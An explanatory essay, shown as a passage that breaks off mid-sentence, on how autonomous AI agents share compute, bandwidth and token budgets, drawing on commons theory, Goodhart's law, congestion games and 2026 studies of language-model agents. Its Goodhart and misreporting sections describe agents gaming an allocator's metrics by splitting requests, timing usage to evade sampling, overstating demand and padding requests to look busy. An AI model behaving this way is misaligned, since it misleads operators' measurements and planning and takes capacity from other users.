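# Sharing Compute, Bandwidth and Token Budgets Among Autonomous Agents: Overuse, Gamed Measures and Allocation Mechanisms

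## What agents share and two ways in which sharing fails

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and decides for itself when to request a resource. Agents built on large language models work in a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. Every round uses resources, and usually nobody fixes the number of rounds in advance. The agent largely decides how many approaches to try, and trying five instead of one uses roughly five times as much.

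An agent mostly uses processor time, bandwidth and tokens. Processor time is time on the chips that run programs and models. Bandwidth is the amount of data a network link can carry each second. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads or writes. Operators meter a model's work in tokens, so a token budget can be a rate (tokens per second) or a total for a task or a month. All these resources are rival, meaning that capacity serving one agent cannot serve another at the same time. An allocator determines which agent gets how much of a resource, and when. It may be a scheduler inside an operating system, a market with prices, or a simple rule.

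In this example, four agents, A to D, share one model endpoint, a network address at which a language model answers requests. The endpoint serves 1,200 tokens a second. A answers customers' questions, B writes and tests software, C summarises documents, and D searches the scientific literature. An equal split gives each agent 300 tokens a second, but each could use more. For example, B can test several fixes in parallel, and D can always search for more papers.

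If one company runs all four, it can install an allocator and enforce its decisions. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and from open environments, which have no central authority. An open environment may have no single allocator.

Common ownership doesn't reliably remove the conflict among four agents of one company. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* shows that even a system with a single overall goal can run into the dilemmas of selfish agents, because each agent chooses based on local information that can be uncertain and late. For example, B has the result of its own failed test but no information about the customer waiting for A.

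### The commons problem

In a commons problem, each user gains from using more of a shared resource, although all would gain if all used less. The economist H. Scott Gordon analyzed this problem in fishing. He surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951 and found that the numbers of traps and fishermen kept rising while landings stayed flat (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, then argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation stemmed from the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus of the catch's value over the cost of catching it. He attributed this to open access, meaning that nobody could keep anyone else off the fishing grounds.

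His model is short. Write E for fishing effort, L for the catch (in money), P for the fish population, C for total cost and R for what the fishermen have left:

P = a − bL
L = cEP
C = qE
R = L − C

Here a is the largest population the ground supports, b the rate at which catches deplete it, c the effectiveness of a unit of effort and q its cost. Substituting the first line into the second gives L = acE / (1 + bcE). The catch rises with effort, but more and more slowly, because every boat reduces the stock for all the others.

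A sole owner would add effort until the last unit brought in just what it cost. A newcomer to an open fishery instead compares his cost with the *average* catch, since that is what he can expect to land. So fishermen keep arriving until the average return falls to the cost q, at which point the surplus R is zero. Suppose the first unit of effort on an untouched ground returns four times its cost (ac = 4q). The sole owner stops at bcE = 1, while effort in the open fishery continues to bcE = 3. The open fishery therefore uses three times the effort to land one and a half times the catch.

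*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the logic famous with the example of a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all of the gain, which Hardin counts as +1. The overgrazing counts as about −1, but all the herdsmen share that loss. He bears only a fraction of it, so he adds another animal. The part he does not bear is an externality, a harm or benefit that one user's action causes to others.

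The endpoint works the same way, with delay in place of overgrazing. Suppose a token is worth 1 unit to an agent when the endpoint is idle, and its value falls linearly as total load rises, reaching zero at 1,200 tokens a second, where the queue is so long that answers come too late to use. If each of the four agents sends 150 tokens a second, a token is worth 0.5 units and each agent gets 75 units a second. Together they get 300 units a second, the most this endpoint can yield.

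Now let A raise its load to 375, which is its best choice while the others stay put. A's return climbs from 75 to about 117. The other three drop to about 47 each, so A has gained 42 units and cost its neighbours 84. But B, C and D have the same reason to send more. Things settle when each sends 240 tokens a second and gets 48 units, 192 in all. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. All four are worse off than they were at 150, and restraint by one of them does not help it: if A alone goes back to 150, its return falls further, to 41. (The price of anarchy expresses such a gap as a ratio of costs.)

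Gordon's fishermen lost the whole surplus because any number of boats could enter the fishery, while these agents lose only about a third of it because their number is fixed at four. But programs are easy to copy. If each agent splits into four workers that each choose their own load, the sixteen workers end up with a combined surplus of about 66 units.

Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that Hardin misidentified the cause of the tragedy. Hardin blamed free choice and growing demand in a world of fixed capacity, but Gordon had already traced the problem to use rights that exclude nobody. On this view, two users are enough to cause the problem, and value can be lost while the resource stays intact. That seems right for the endpoint, where heavy use in one second doesn't reduce capacity in the next. Buying enough hardware to double capacity to 2,400 tokens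 a second would not reduce the share wasted in the model above, because it would double both what the agents get and what they could have had.

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, applied the argument to artificial agents and discussed conventions among the agents, division of the resource into private parts, and Hardin's agreed coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had already shown in 1990 that communities can sustain a shared resource by their own rules, so Turner overstates the problem when he describes a commons that rational agents use near its capacity as doomed. His application of the argument to machines has held up better. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, cite him as the start of AI work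 on the problem and list compute capacity and rate-limited infrastructure among the places where it can arise.

### The Goodhart effect

In the example, capping each agent at 150 tokens a second would restore the full 300 units. This simple fix works only because the four agents are identical. When agents' needs differ, an allocator has to divide capacity according to something it can observe, such as tokens requested, hours reserved or jobs finished. That quantity is a proxy for the useful work the operator cares about.

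Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, saw proxies fail in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the targeted measures fared worst. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. He recalled this as a throwaway line based on limited observation, in an account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

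Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities Goodhart's law concerns are real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For example, an operator may find in last year's logs that agents which requested more tokens also finished more work. That pattern held when a large request brought no advantage, but it may not hold once large requests earn a larger share.

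The term "Goodhart effect" now covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and admits whatever scores above a threshold on M. An allocator that serves the highest-scoring requests first is a regulator of this kind.

The regressional variant occurs even when no agent cheats. Let M equal G plus random error. Requests reach the top of the queue partly because they are worth more and partly because the allocator overestimated them. If true worth and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of a request's lead over the average score is error. If the average score is 50, a request that scores 90 is worth 70 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.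 *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. They can both be right, because the correction fixes the estimate without removing the noise. The harm depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous worth, then among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. A scheduler whose scores are occasionally wrong by a factor of a thousand could therefore serve the most overestimated requests first.

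In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy held. Suppose an allocator is meant to increase the number of finished tokens and uses the number of requests in progress as its proxy. More requests in progress lead to more finished tokens as long as the working data for all of them fits in the chips' memory. Past that point, the server has to discard intermediate results and compute them again, so output drops while the proxy keeps rising. Logs from ordinary days will not contain this change, and *Embedded Agency* notes that such a change is harder to foresee than regressional error because it happens abruptly.

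Causal failures come from the allocator's own intervention and can happen even when nobody has misread the data. Short queues and quick results occur together because light load causes both. An operator who notices the correlation and caps the queue at ten requests gets a short queue, but the agents turned away retry every few seconds and finish no sooner. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which teaches the students nothing.

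The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Suppose the allocator gives priority to agents that complete many requests. C, which used to summarise a forty-page report in one request, now sends one request per page and moves to the front of the queue. It does no more useful work than before and repeats its instructions forty times. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed case in colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The incentive causes the behaviour by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. Agents can also exploit a metric that offers them no reward. For example, if the operator samples usage on the hour, D can run its heaviest searches at ten past.

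The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" isn't what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since the regularities Goodhart described broke down under pressure, whereas the noise in a score is there from the start. The distinction is still useful to someone running a scheduler because the problems need different fixes. Statistical methods can deal with noise, and a load test can find the point where memory runs out, but neither does much about an agent that adapts to whatever the allocator measures next.

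### From overuse to misreporting

Solving the commons problem can create the adversarial Goodhart effect. Without an allocator, agents overuse the endpoint. An allocator can prevent this, but it needs a measure to set each agent's share, and agents can then gain by manipulating that measure.

Suppose each of the four agents can use 400 tokens a second, 1,600 in all. The allocator asks each agent for its demand and divides the 1,200 available tokens in proportion to the answers. If all four answer truthfully, each gets 300. D can get more with a misreport, a declared demand (or value) that differs from the true one. If D declares 600, it gets the full 400 it can use, and the others drop to 267 each. The others can also overstate their demand, and the declarations climb until they reach the maximum the allocator accepts. If that maximum is 1,200, then in equilibrium all four declare 1,200 and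 each receives 300.

That is the division they started with, but the misreporting still does harm. The declarations now add up to 4,800 tokens a second against a true need of 1,600, so an operator who uses them to plan the next hardware purchase will buy three times as much as the agents need. An agent that keeps declaring its true need of 400 while the other three declare 1,200 gets the smallest share, 120 tokens a second.

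A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its demand or its values, whatever the others report. Proportional division fails this test. A fixed split of 300 tokens a second each passes because the allocator ignores the reports, but when A needs only 100, the other 200 go unused while B, C and D queue. Strategyproofness covers only what agents declare. If the allocator goes by past use instead, an agent can send requests it doesn't need in order to look busy, without misreporting anything.

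## Identifying the kind of contention

A fixed split leaves capacity idle, and dividing capacity by declared demand encourages agents to overstate their demand. Either may still be better than having no allocator, but how much better depends on the resource, because agents left to themselves can waste almost none of it or almost all of it. Four questions, asked in this order, help an operator find out. Does one agent's use slow the others? Does use today reduce capacity tomorrow? Does the agent bear its own delay? How does capacity compare with the number of agents? Each answer leads to a different game, which in game theory means a set of players, the choices open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of choices.

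### Does one agent's use slow the others?

An operator can test whether A and B compete by holding A's work constant, raising B's load and measuring A's slowdown. Slowdown is the time a job takes when sharing, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. If A's slowdown stays at 1 as B goes from idle to full load, the two don't compete, and an allocator would add overhead without any benefit.

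Sharing can even lower each agent's cost. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, describe players who split the cost of the connections they share. Suppose four agents use an old model that costs 4 units an hour to keep loaded, a newer model costs 1.1, and the agents on each model split its cost equally. Each agent now pays 1 unit an hour. An agent that switched alone would pay 1.1, so none switches, although each would pay only 0.275 if all four did. Announcing a date for everyone to switch solves this without rationing.

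More often, use does slow the others, as at the endpoint in the running example, where a token is worth 1 − X/1,200 at total load X. The lecture chapter *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* solves this game for any number of players. Write C for capacity, x for one agent's load and T for the load of all the others. The agent's return is

x(1 − (x + T)/C)

which is largest at x = (C − T)/2, half of whatever the others leave free. If n identical agents all follow this rule, then T = (n − 1)x and each ends up sending C/(n + 1). Their total load is nC/(n + 1) and their combined value nC/(n + 1)². The best possible total load is C/2, with a value of C/4, so the fraction of the value that survives is

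4n/(n + 1)²

The four agents at the endpoint again end up at 240 tokens a second each, 960 in all, and together obtain 64% of the possible 300 units. A single agent would obtain all of them, two would obtain 89%, ten would obtain 33% and a hundred would obtain about 4%.

At the equilibrium, one more token from A would add 0.2 units of value but slow A's other 240 tokens, reducing their value by 0.2 units, so A gains nothing by adding it. B, C and D would lose another 0.6 units between them, which A ignores. As the number of agents, n, grows, each agent's own tokens make up less of the total, so it ignores more of the harm. Charging agents for the harm they ignore can restore the optimum.

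The chapter also describes equilibria in which no agent gets anything. If each of the four agents sends 400 tokens a second, any three of them fill the endpoint, so the fourth gets nothing whatever it does and has no reason to cut back. These equilibria disappear if each token costs the sender even a little, because an agent that earns nothing then does better by stopping.

The agents may never settle at 240. Suppose all four start at the optimum of 150 and revise their loads at the same moment, each assuming that the others will stay put. They all jump to 375, the total hits 1,500 and every answer comes too late. Each then sees 1,125 from the others and drops to 37.5, then jumps to about 544. If they revise one after another instead, they approach 240. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that a bound on the loss at equilibrium means more when players can be expected to get there. If an operator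 sees loads swing together, the agents should probably revise at staggered times, even if other problems also need fixing.

A load of 300 units is best for the four agents. If somebody else benefits from their output, the best load may be higher, and some of the use above 300 may not be "waste". The chapter solves almost the same equations for companies that each decide how much of a product to make. These companies "overproduce" and lose profit, but their customers get lower prices.

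### Several endpoints or links

So far the agents have chosen how much to send, but often the amount is fixed and they choose only where to send it. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of a conference paper from a decade earlier, proposed the price of anarchy as a measure of the efficiency lost when agents make this choice themselves. It is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable cost. In the paper's model, agents send fixed amounts of traffic over parallel links, and the cost is the expected load on the busiest link.

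When two agents with one job each choose between two identical endpoints by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing its choice, since the other is equally likely to be at either endpoint. They collide half the time, so the busiest endpoint carries 1.5 jobs on average, compared with 1 under an agreed split. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that this ratio of 3/2 is the worst possible for two identical links, however many agents there are. The ratio can reach about 1.62 with two links of different speeds, and with m links it grows slowly but without bound, roughly as log m / log log m.

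The loss in the coin-tossing case comes entirely from a lack of coordination, since one agent at each endpoint is also an equilibrium. Roughgarden and Tardos use the price of stability for such cases, which is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the optimal cost. Here it is 1, so an operator can publish the assignment of one agent to each endpoint, and no agent will have a reason to depart from it. In the load game, even the best equilibrium loses 36% of the value, and publishing it would not help.

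An example published by the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 shows a loss that no announcement removes. Traffic can use a slow route that always takes 1 hour, or a fast route that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all traffic on it. The fast route never takes longer than the slow one, so everyone chooses it and travels for 1 hour. If a planner sends only a fraction x that way, the average time is x² + (1 − x) hours, which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at x = 1/2. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the first average to the second, is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

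That number is a general limit when delay on every link is a linear function of its traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, prove that the average delay under selfish routing is then at most 4/3 of the minimum, whatever the size or shape of the network. They assume that each user controls a negligible part of the traffic. Four agents with a quarter each can do a little better in Pigou's example, because three on the fast route and one on the slow route is also an equilibrium, with an average delay of about 0.81.

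The 4/3 bound can fail when delay rises steeply with traffic. Suppose the fast route's delay is x¹⁰ instead of x, so that it stays quick until nearly full and then jams. Everyone still takes it and has a delay of 1, while a planner could get the average down to about 0.28, a ratio of about 3.5. Steeper curves can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Servers with queues have steep curves. Wu and Starobinski study parallel links where requests arrive at random and wait in line, and find that the worst-case ratio equals the number of links, so for four parallel model servers it is 4. Roughgarden and Tardos show that, for any delay curve that never falls as traffic rises, selfish routing causes no more total delay than the best routing of twice as much traffic. None of these bounds covers agents that also choose how much to send.

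Extra capacity can make selfish routing worse, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered. Suppose jobs can go through two chains of services. In the upper chain, the first step takes time x, where x is the fraction of jobs using that step, and the second always takes 1. In the lower chain, the first step always takes 1 and the second takes x. Half the jobs use each chain, and every job takes 3/2. The operator then adds an instant connection from the middle of the upper chain to the middle of the lower one. Jobs can now take both variable steps and skip the fixed ones, and since a variable step never takes longer than 1, they all do. Each variable step then takes 1, so every job takes 2. No job gains by going back to its old chain, because that would also take 2.

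*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) invokes Braess's paradox to warn against linking Britain's research computers without rules on where jobs go. It reports that such a federation can minimise average delay while concentrating load on the receiving system. The comparison is a bit loose, because everyone ends up slower in Braess's network, whereas here the average improves and one site takes on the extra load. This second pattern is probably the more common trap, since an operator who tracks only the average will count it as a success.

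### Does use today reduce capacity tomorrow?

The endpoint starts every second afresh. A monthly token budget that several agents share does not: whatever A spends in the first week is gone for B in the fourth. Between these cases lie resources that regrow at a rate that depends on how much is left. The standard model comes from fisheries and makes growth logistic. If S is the current stock, K the most the resource can hold, r the growth rate and H the total taken in a period, then

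next S = S + rS(1 − S/K) − H

Growth is small when the stock is nearly full or nearly gone. It peaks at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest amount users can take every period indefinitely.

Suppose four agents share an allowance of at most 1 million tokens, with r = 0.2 an hour. Regrowth peaks at 50,000 tokens an hour, when the stock is 500,000. A total draw of 60,000 an hour therefore exhausts the allowance from any starting level. A draw of 37,500 an hour matches regrowth at a stock of either 750,000 or 250,000. A small dip below 750,000 speeds up regrowth and the stock recovers, but a small dip below 250,000 slows regrowth and the stock slides towards zero. So an operator needs to watch the stock as well as the rate of use.

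Few computing resources regrow as fish stocks do, at a rate that depends on how much is left. Most allowances refill at a constant rate, so running one down does no lasting damage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who modelled a shared energy reserve, say they added stock-dependent renewal to make the threshold measurable. The model matters where heavy use damages the source, for example when a provider responds to each overload by lowering the customer's limit.

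*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rate-limited service that many AI assistants share, and uses a simple stock game as one of three test cases. In each round, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the stock, where n is the number of players, and a heavy user takes twice that. The remaining stock then regrows, up to capacity. If there are four players and all are restrained, they take half the stock each round and it all regrows, so each player collects an eighth of capacity every round for as long as the game lasts.

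If one of the four always takes double, it collects a quarter of capacity in the first round. The stock then shrinks and, under these rules, levels off at 4/9 of capacity. At that level the heavy user gets a ninth of capacity per round, less than the eighth it would get if all four held back. But it gets more than an eighth in each of the first 12 rounds, and its total stays ahead for about 50. Willis and colleagues play 20 rounds, so the heavy user comes out ahead over that span if the others keep holding back. A second permanent heavy user drives the stock towards zero, and if all four take double in the first round, they use up the whole stock and it cannot regrow.

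Economists express an agent's patience as a discount factor, the weight it gives to a payoff one round ahead. At 0.95, a payoff 14 rounds away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what happens to their reserve when each user maximises only its own service. At 0.95 the reserve survives, and it runs down only when users give the future less weight. So self-interest need not destroy a stock that the same users will need later, which differs from Gordon's fishery. The language-model agents in their experiment, however, depleted the reserve when it was scarce, as impatient users would. The paper also cites work by Dutta and Sundaram, who showed that independent users can leave a resource intact and still get less from it than they could.

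Agents that share no stock but interact repeatedly can also restrain themselves if they are patient. Suppose A to D each keep to 150 tokens a second and would respond to any breach by sending 240 from then on. If A exceeds the limit, it gains 42 units once and loses 27 in every later round, so A does at least as well by holding back if its discount factor is at least 0.61. This works only if the others notice the breach, and it does not deter an agent that is about to shut down, since that agent has no later rounds in which to lose anything.

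### Does the agent bear its own delay?

In the load game, the total stays at 960 tokens a second only because each agent suffers from the congestion it helps to cause. Suppose D does not, because its literature search runs overnight and nobody is waiting for it. D then sends 600 tokens a second regardless of delay and has no reason to send less. The best that A, B and C can do is send 150 each, and each gets about 19 units instead of 48.

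The early internet had a version of this problem. Nagle (1985) pointed out in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* that a switch that forwards packets in order of arrival gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets. Each computer therefore does best by sending more, while the total that gets through falls. The total can fall to zero even if the switch has unlimited memory, because every packet carries a lifetime in seconds, and under overload the queue grows until packets wait nearly that long. The switch discards expired packets and forwards those with one second left, which the next switch discards after subtracting a second. Nagle's first experiment did not reach that state because the sending program gave up before the queue was long enough.

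A model endpoint can fail in the same way. If requests queue for longer than agents will wait, the endpoint spends its time writing answers for agents that have stopped waiting. Retries make this worse. Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, described computers resending slow packets until the network carried several copies of each, and called this congestion collapse. Its signs are fully busy hardware, many duplicate requests and few finished jobs.

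Nagle sorted the remedies for a commons problem into cooperative, authoritarian and market ones. Cooperative remedies, in which everyone agrees to behave well, work for small groups but tend to break down as the groups grow. Authoritarian remedies work if good behaviour is easy to monitor, which he doubted was true in this case. By a market remedy, he meant changing the rules so that each player's best strategy also suits everyone else. He proposed one such change, which was to give each sender a separate queue and serve the queues in turn.

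In practice, computers on the internet have mostly cooperated. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) requires a sender to slow down when packets go missing, though nothing stops a sender from ignoring it. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) analyzed what would happen if every sender tuned these rules for its own benefit. With Reno, an older method of recovering lost packets, and switches that simply drop whatever doesn't fit, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient. With SACK, a newer method in which the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, it was very inefficient. This is probably because a sender that transmits too aggressively under Reno loses several packets at once and stalls, while under SACK it recovers easily. If so, an improvement that helped each sender also removed the penalty that had restrained them all, and making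 retries painless for agents is likely to have a similar effect. Akella and colleagues found that a very simple rule at the switch, which needs no record of individual senders, was enough to restore efficiency.

Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, are the clearest current case of agents that don't bear the delay they cause. Many now collect training data for AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told an internet engineering meeting in July 2025 that its bandwidth use had risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. In an April 2025 statement, republished in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025), it said that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

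Bot requests tend to use more of Wikimedia's resources than human ones because bots request less popular pages. Human readers tend to want the same few pages at the same time, so Wikimedia can often serve them from a cache, a nearby store of recently requested pages. A crawler going through the whole site requests many pages that nobody else has opened lately, and those requests are more likely to reach the main data centres. Crawlers also request pages from the foundation's bug tracker and code-review system. Wikimedia built its system to absorb sudden rushes of readers after big news events, and it says the higher baseline traffic leaves less capacity for them.

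Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites with traffic that looked like a deliberate attack. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, so there is little excuse for crawling it. I think this crawling reflects incentives more than bad manners, because a crawler's operator gains little by switching to the downloads when Wikimedia pays for the crawl traffic.

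### How does capacity compare with the number of agents?

Some jobs are useless if they run too slowly. Suppose each of the four agents now has a job that fails unless it gets 400 tokens a second, and the endpoint has room for three such jobs. An agent gains 1 unit if its job runs, loses 1 if the job fails for lack of capacity, and gets nothing if it stays out. Any outcome in which exactly three agents enter is an equilibrium, but each agent would prefer that another agent wait.

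If they can't agree on who waits, each may enter at random. An agent is indifferent between entering and staying out when the chance that all three others enter is one half, so each enters with a probability of about 0.79. All four then collide about 40% of the time, and each agent earns zero on average. If they took turns staying out, each would average 0.75 units a round, so without coordination they lose the entire gain even though they are only one place short.

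*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) studies a larger version, named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people who know only past attendance decide whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. No forecast can be right for everybody, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

Arthur simulated this by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating and people kept switching rules. Zambrano later explained the apparent randomness by showing that attendance in the simulation resembles the game's mixed-strategy equilibria, where people go with some probability.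 Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem into the minority game in 1997. In its usual form, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win.

Even if attendance averages 60, a night with 70 people disappoints all 70, and a night with 50 leaves places empty. Agents that use the same usage chart to pick a quiet hour for their batch jobs face this problem. A better chart won't help if they all respond to it in the same way, but reservations or a rota will.

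Whether there is a problem can also depend on the number of agents. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* has an example in which each user of a resource gets 1.1 − 0.1m when m agents use it, and each agent that stays away gets 0.1. With five or more agents, the total payoff is highest when five use the resource. With up to five agents, everyone uses it, which is also the best outcome, so an operator who tested with four would see no conflict. With six to nine, everyone still uses it, which is too many. With ten or more, nine or ten use it and the rest stay away. With 20 agents, the best total is 4.5 units, while the equilibria yield 2.9 or 2.0.

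### From symptoms to remedies

Real systems often mix these games. For instance, agents may choose both an endpoint and how much load to send, and then the operator has to deal with both problems.

| What the operator sees | Game | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs take as long together as alone | No contention | No allocator |
| Agents stay on a costly shared option although a joint move would be cheaper | Coordination | An announced switching date |
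| Everyone slows as load rises, and adding agents reduces useful output | Load game | A cap on each agent, or a charge per token |
| One endpoint is crowded while another is idle, or a new link slows everyone | Routing | Central placement of jobs, or a charge on the crowded route |
| A shared allowance shrinks from one period to the next | Stock | A limit on the total draw, below peak regrowth |
| One agent's load stays high however slow the service gets | Delay falls on others | Separate queues, limits per agent, or a cheaper route such as bulk downloads |
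| Hardware is fully busy, but few jobs finish and many requests are repeats | Congestion collapse | Early refusal, removal of expired requests, longer waits between retries |
| Crowded and empty periods alternate unpredictably | El Farol or minority game | Reservations or a rota |

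## What language-model agents do when nothing limits them

The games in the previous section assume players who work out their best response. Language models may instead hold back where a self-interested player would not, or use up a resource that such a player would preserve. Three studies from 2026 gave language models a shared resource and let them decide how to use it.

### A shared energy reserve

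Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model act as electricity users sharing a reserve. Each user has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours by day and needs 10 at night, though it can do without 3 of those. Each is therefore 2.75 kilowatt-hours short of its full need, or 11 a round for the group. The reserve holds 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest under the logistic rule of the stock model.

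Every round, each agent decides how much of its surplus to store or contribute, how much to cut its use and how much to request from the reserve. It can't request more than it still needs, and if the reserve runs short, every agent gets the same fraction of its request. The prompt instructs each agent to keep up its own supply for as long as the run lasts. It contains no request to cooperate, but it includes a warning that heavy drawing lowers future capacity "for everyone, including you". The agents can't communicate or see what the others took, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

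The experimenters varied how fast the reserve regrows and ran each setting ten times per model. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level and averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level. The last two columns give the gap they calculated for users who each maximise only their own service, at two discount factors.

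| Group's need and peak renewal (kWh a round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interest, 0.90 | Self-interest, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 11 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 |
| 11 and 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 |
| 16.2 and 13.5 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0 |

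All three models kept the reserve healthy until need exceeded peak renewal, then drained it. With need at 11 and peak renewal at 9.17, 29 of the 30 runs ended a round with the reserve practically empty, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents asked for roughly what they needed, as requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak renewal and need was 1.2 times peak renewal. GPT-5.4-mini requested only 4% more than peak renewal but still emptied the reserve in all ten runs.

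The reserve would have roughly held if each of the four agents had used about half a kilowatt-hour less per round. The shortfall was about 1.8 kilowatt-hours a round, and together the agents could do without 12. The study's scoring sets a penalty of half a unit for each kilowatt-hour an agent forgoes and 1 unit for each it buys from the grid, so each agent would lose about a quarter of a unit a round by making that cut. Once the reserve is empty, it does not regrow unless agents put energy back, and each agent is short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours every round and loses at least 1.4 units.

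Unlike Gordon's fishermen, self-interested users would preserve this resource if their discount factor were at least 0.94. In the two main scarcity settings, the models' gaps match those of users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92, which is why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the failure short-sighted.

The match fails in the last row of the table, where both renewal and need are higher. Users with a discount factor of 0.90 would leave a gap of 0.193 there, but the models left gaps more than three times as large, so no single degree of impatience fits all the results. The models may instead have paid little attention to renewal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list a partial grasp of renewal among the possible causes, along with limited planning and failure to coordinate.

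An agent that drains the reserve because it expects the others to do so could also look impatient. If it expects the other three to take all they need, it would have to cut its own use by 1.8 kilowatt-hours every round to save the reserve. At a discount factor of 0.95, it loses roughly as much by doing that as by letting the reserve run out. The calculation behind the self-interest columns searched for one approximate equilibrium among simple fixed policies, so it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which patient users drain the reserve because each expects the rest to do so.

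The right remedy depends on why the agents drain the reserve. If draining it is the rational choice, explaining the situation to them won't help, and the operator has to change what they gain from drawing. If they are short-sighted, it might be enough to show them the round in which the reserve will run out at the current rate. The study tested no remedy, but this one may be too weak, because the agents already had a warning in the prompt, and more reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but had no measurable effect on the other two models. A cap on the total draw works in either case. A penalty that arrives many rounds later would be a poor choice for agents that neglect later rounds.

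### A resource with room for only some agents

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a game like El Farol. In each round, seven agents each decide whether to try to access a resource with room for between one and six of them. An agent scores +1 if it tries and the resource can serve everyone who tried, or if it holds back and the resource cannot serve everyone who tried, and −1 otherwise. Johnson's main measure is overload, the share of rounds in which more agents try than the resource can serve.

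He compared five populations of increasing sophistication:

- identical agents that toss a weighted coin
- identical agents that adapt to their results
- agents built on different models
- agents on different models that also adapt
- agents that adapt and also form groups, which Johnson calls tribes

When the resource had room for fewer than half of the agents, the coin-tossers had the least overload. When it had room for more than half, the two most sophisticated populations had almost no overload. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether sophistication helps, and that an operator can know this ratio before deployment. By this reasoning, seven electric cars should run identical, simple software if they share two charging stations, and varied models that learn if they share five.

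The setup explains much of this result. Johnson gave the coin-tossers an access probability of C/N, capacity divided by the number of agents, so their average demand equals capacity by construction. The language models never see the capacity. They read a string of digits showing how many agents tried in recent rounds and assign probabilities to the next digit. Separate code, which does know the capacity, adds up these probabilities to get f, the forecast chance that demand will fit. It then sets the agent's chance of trying to

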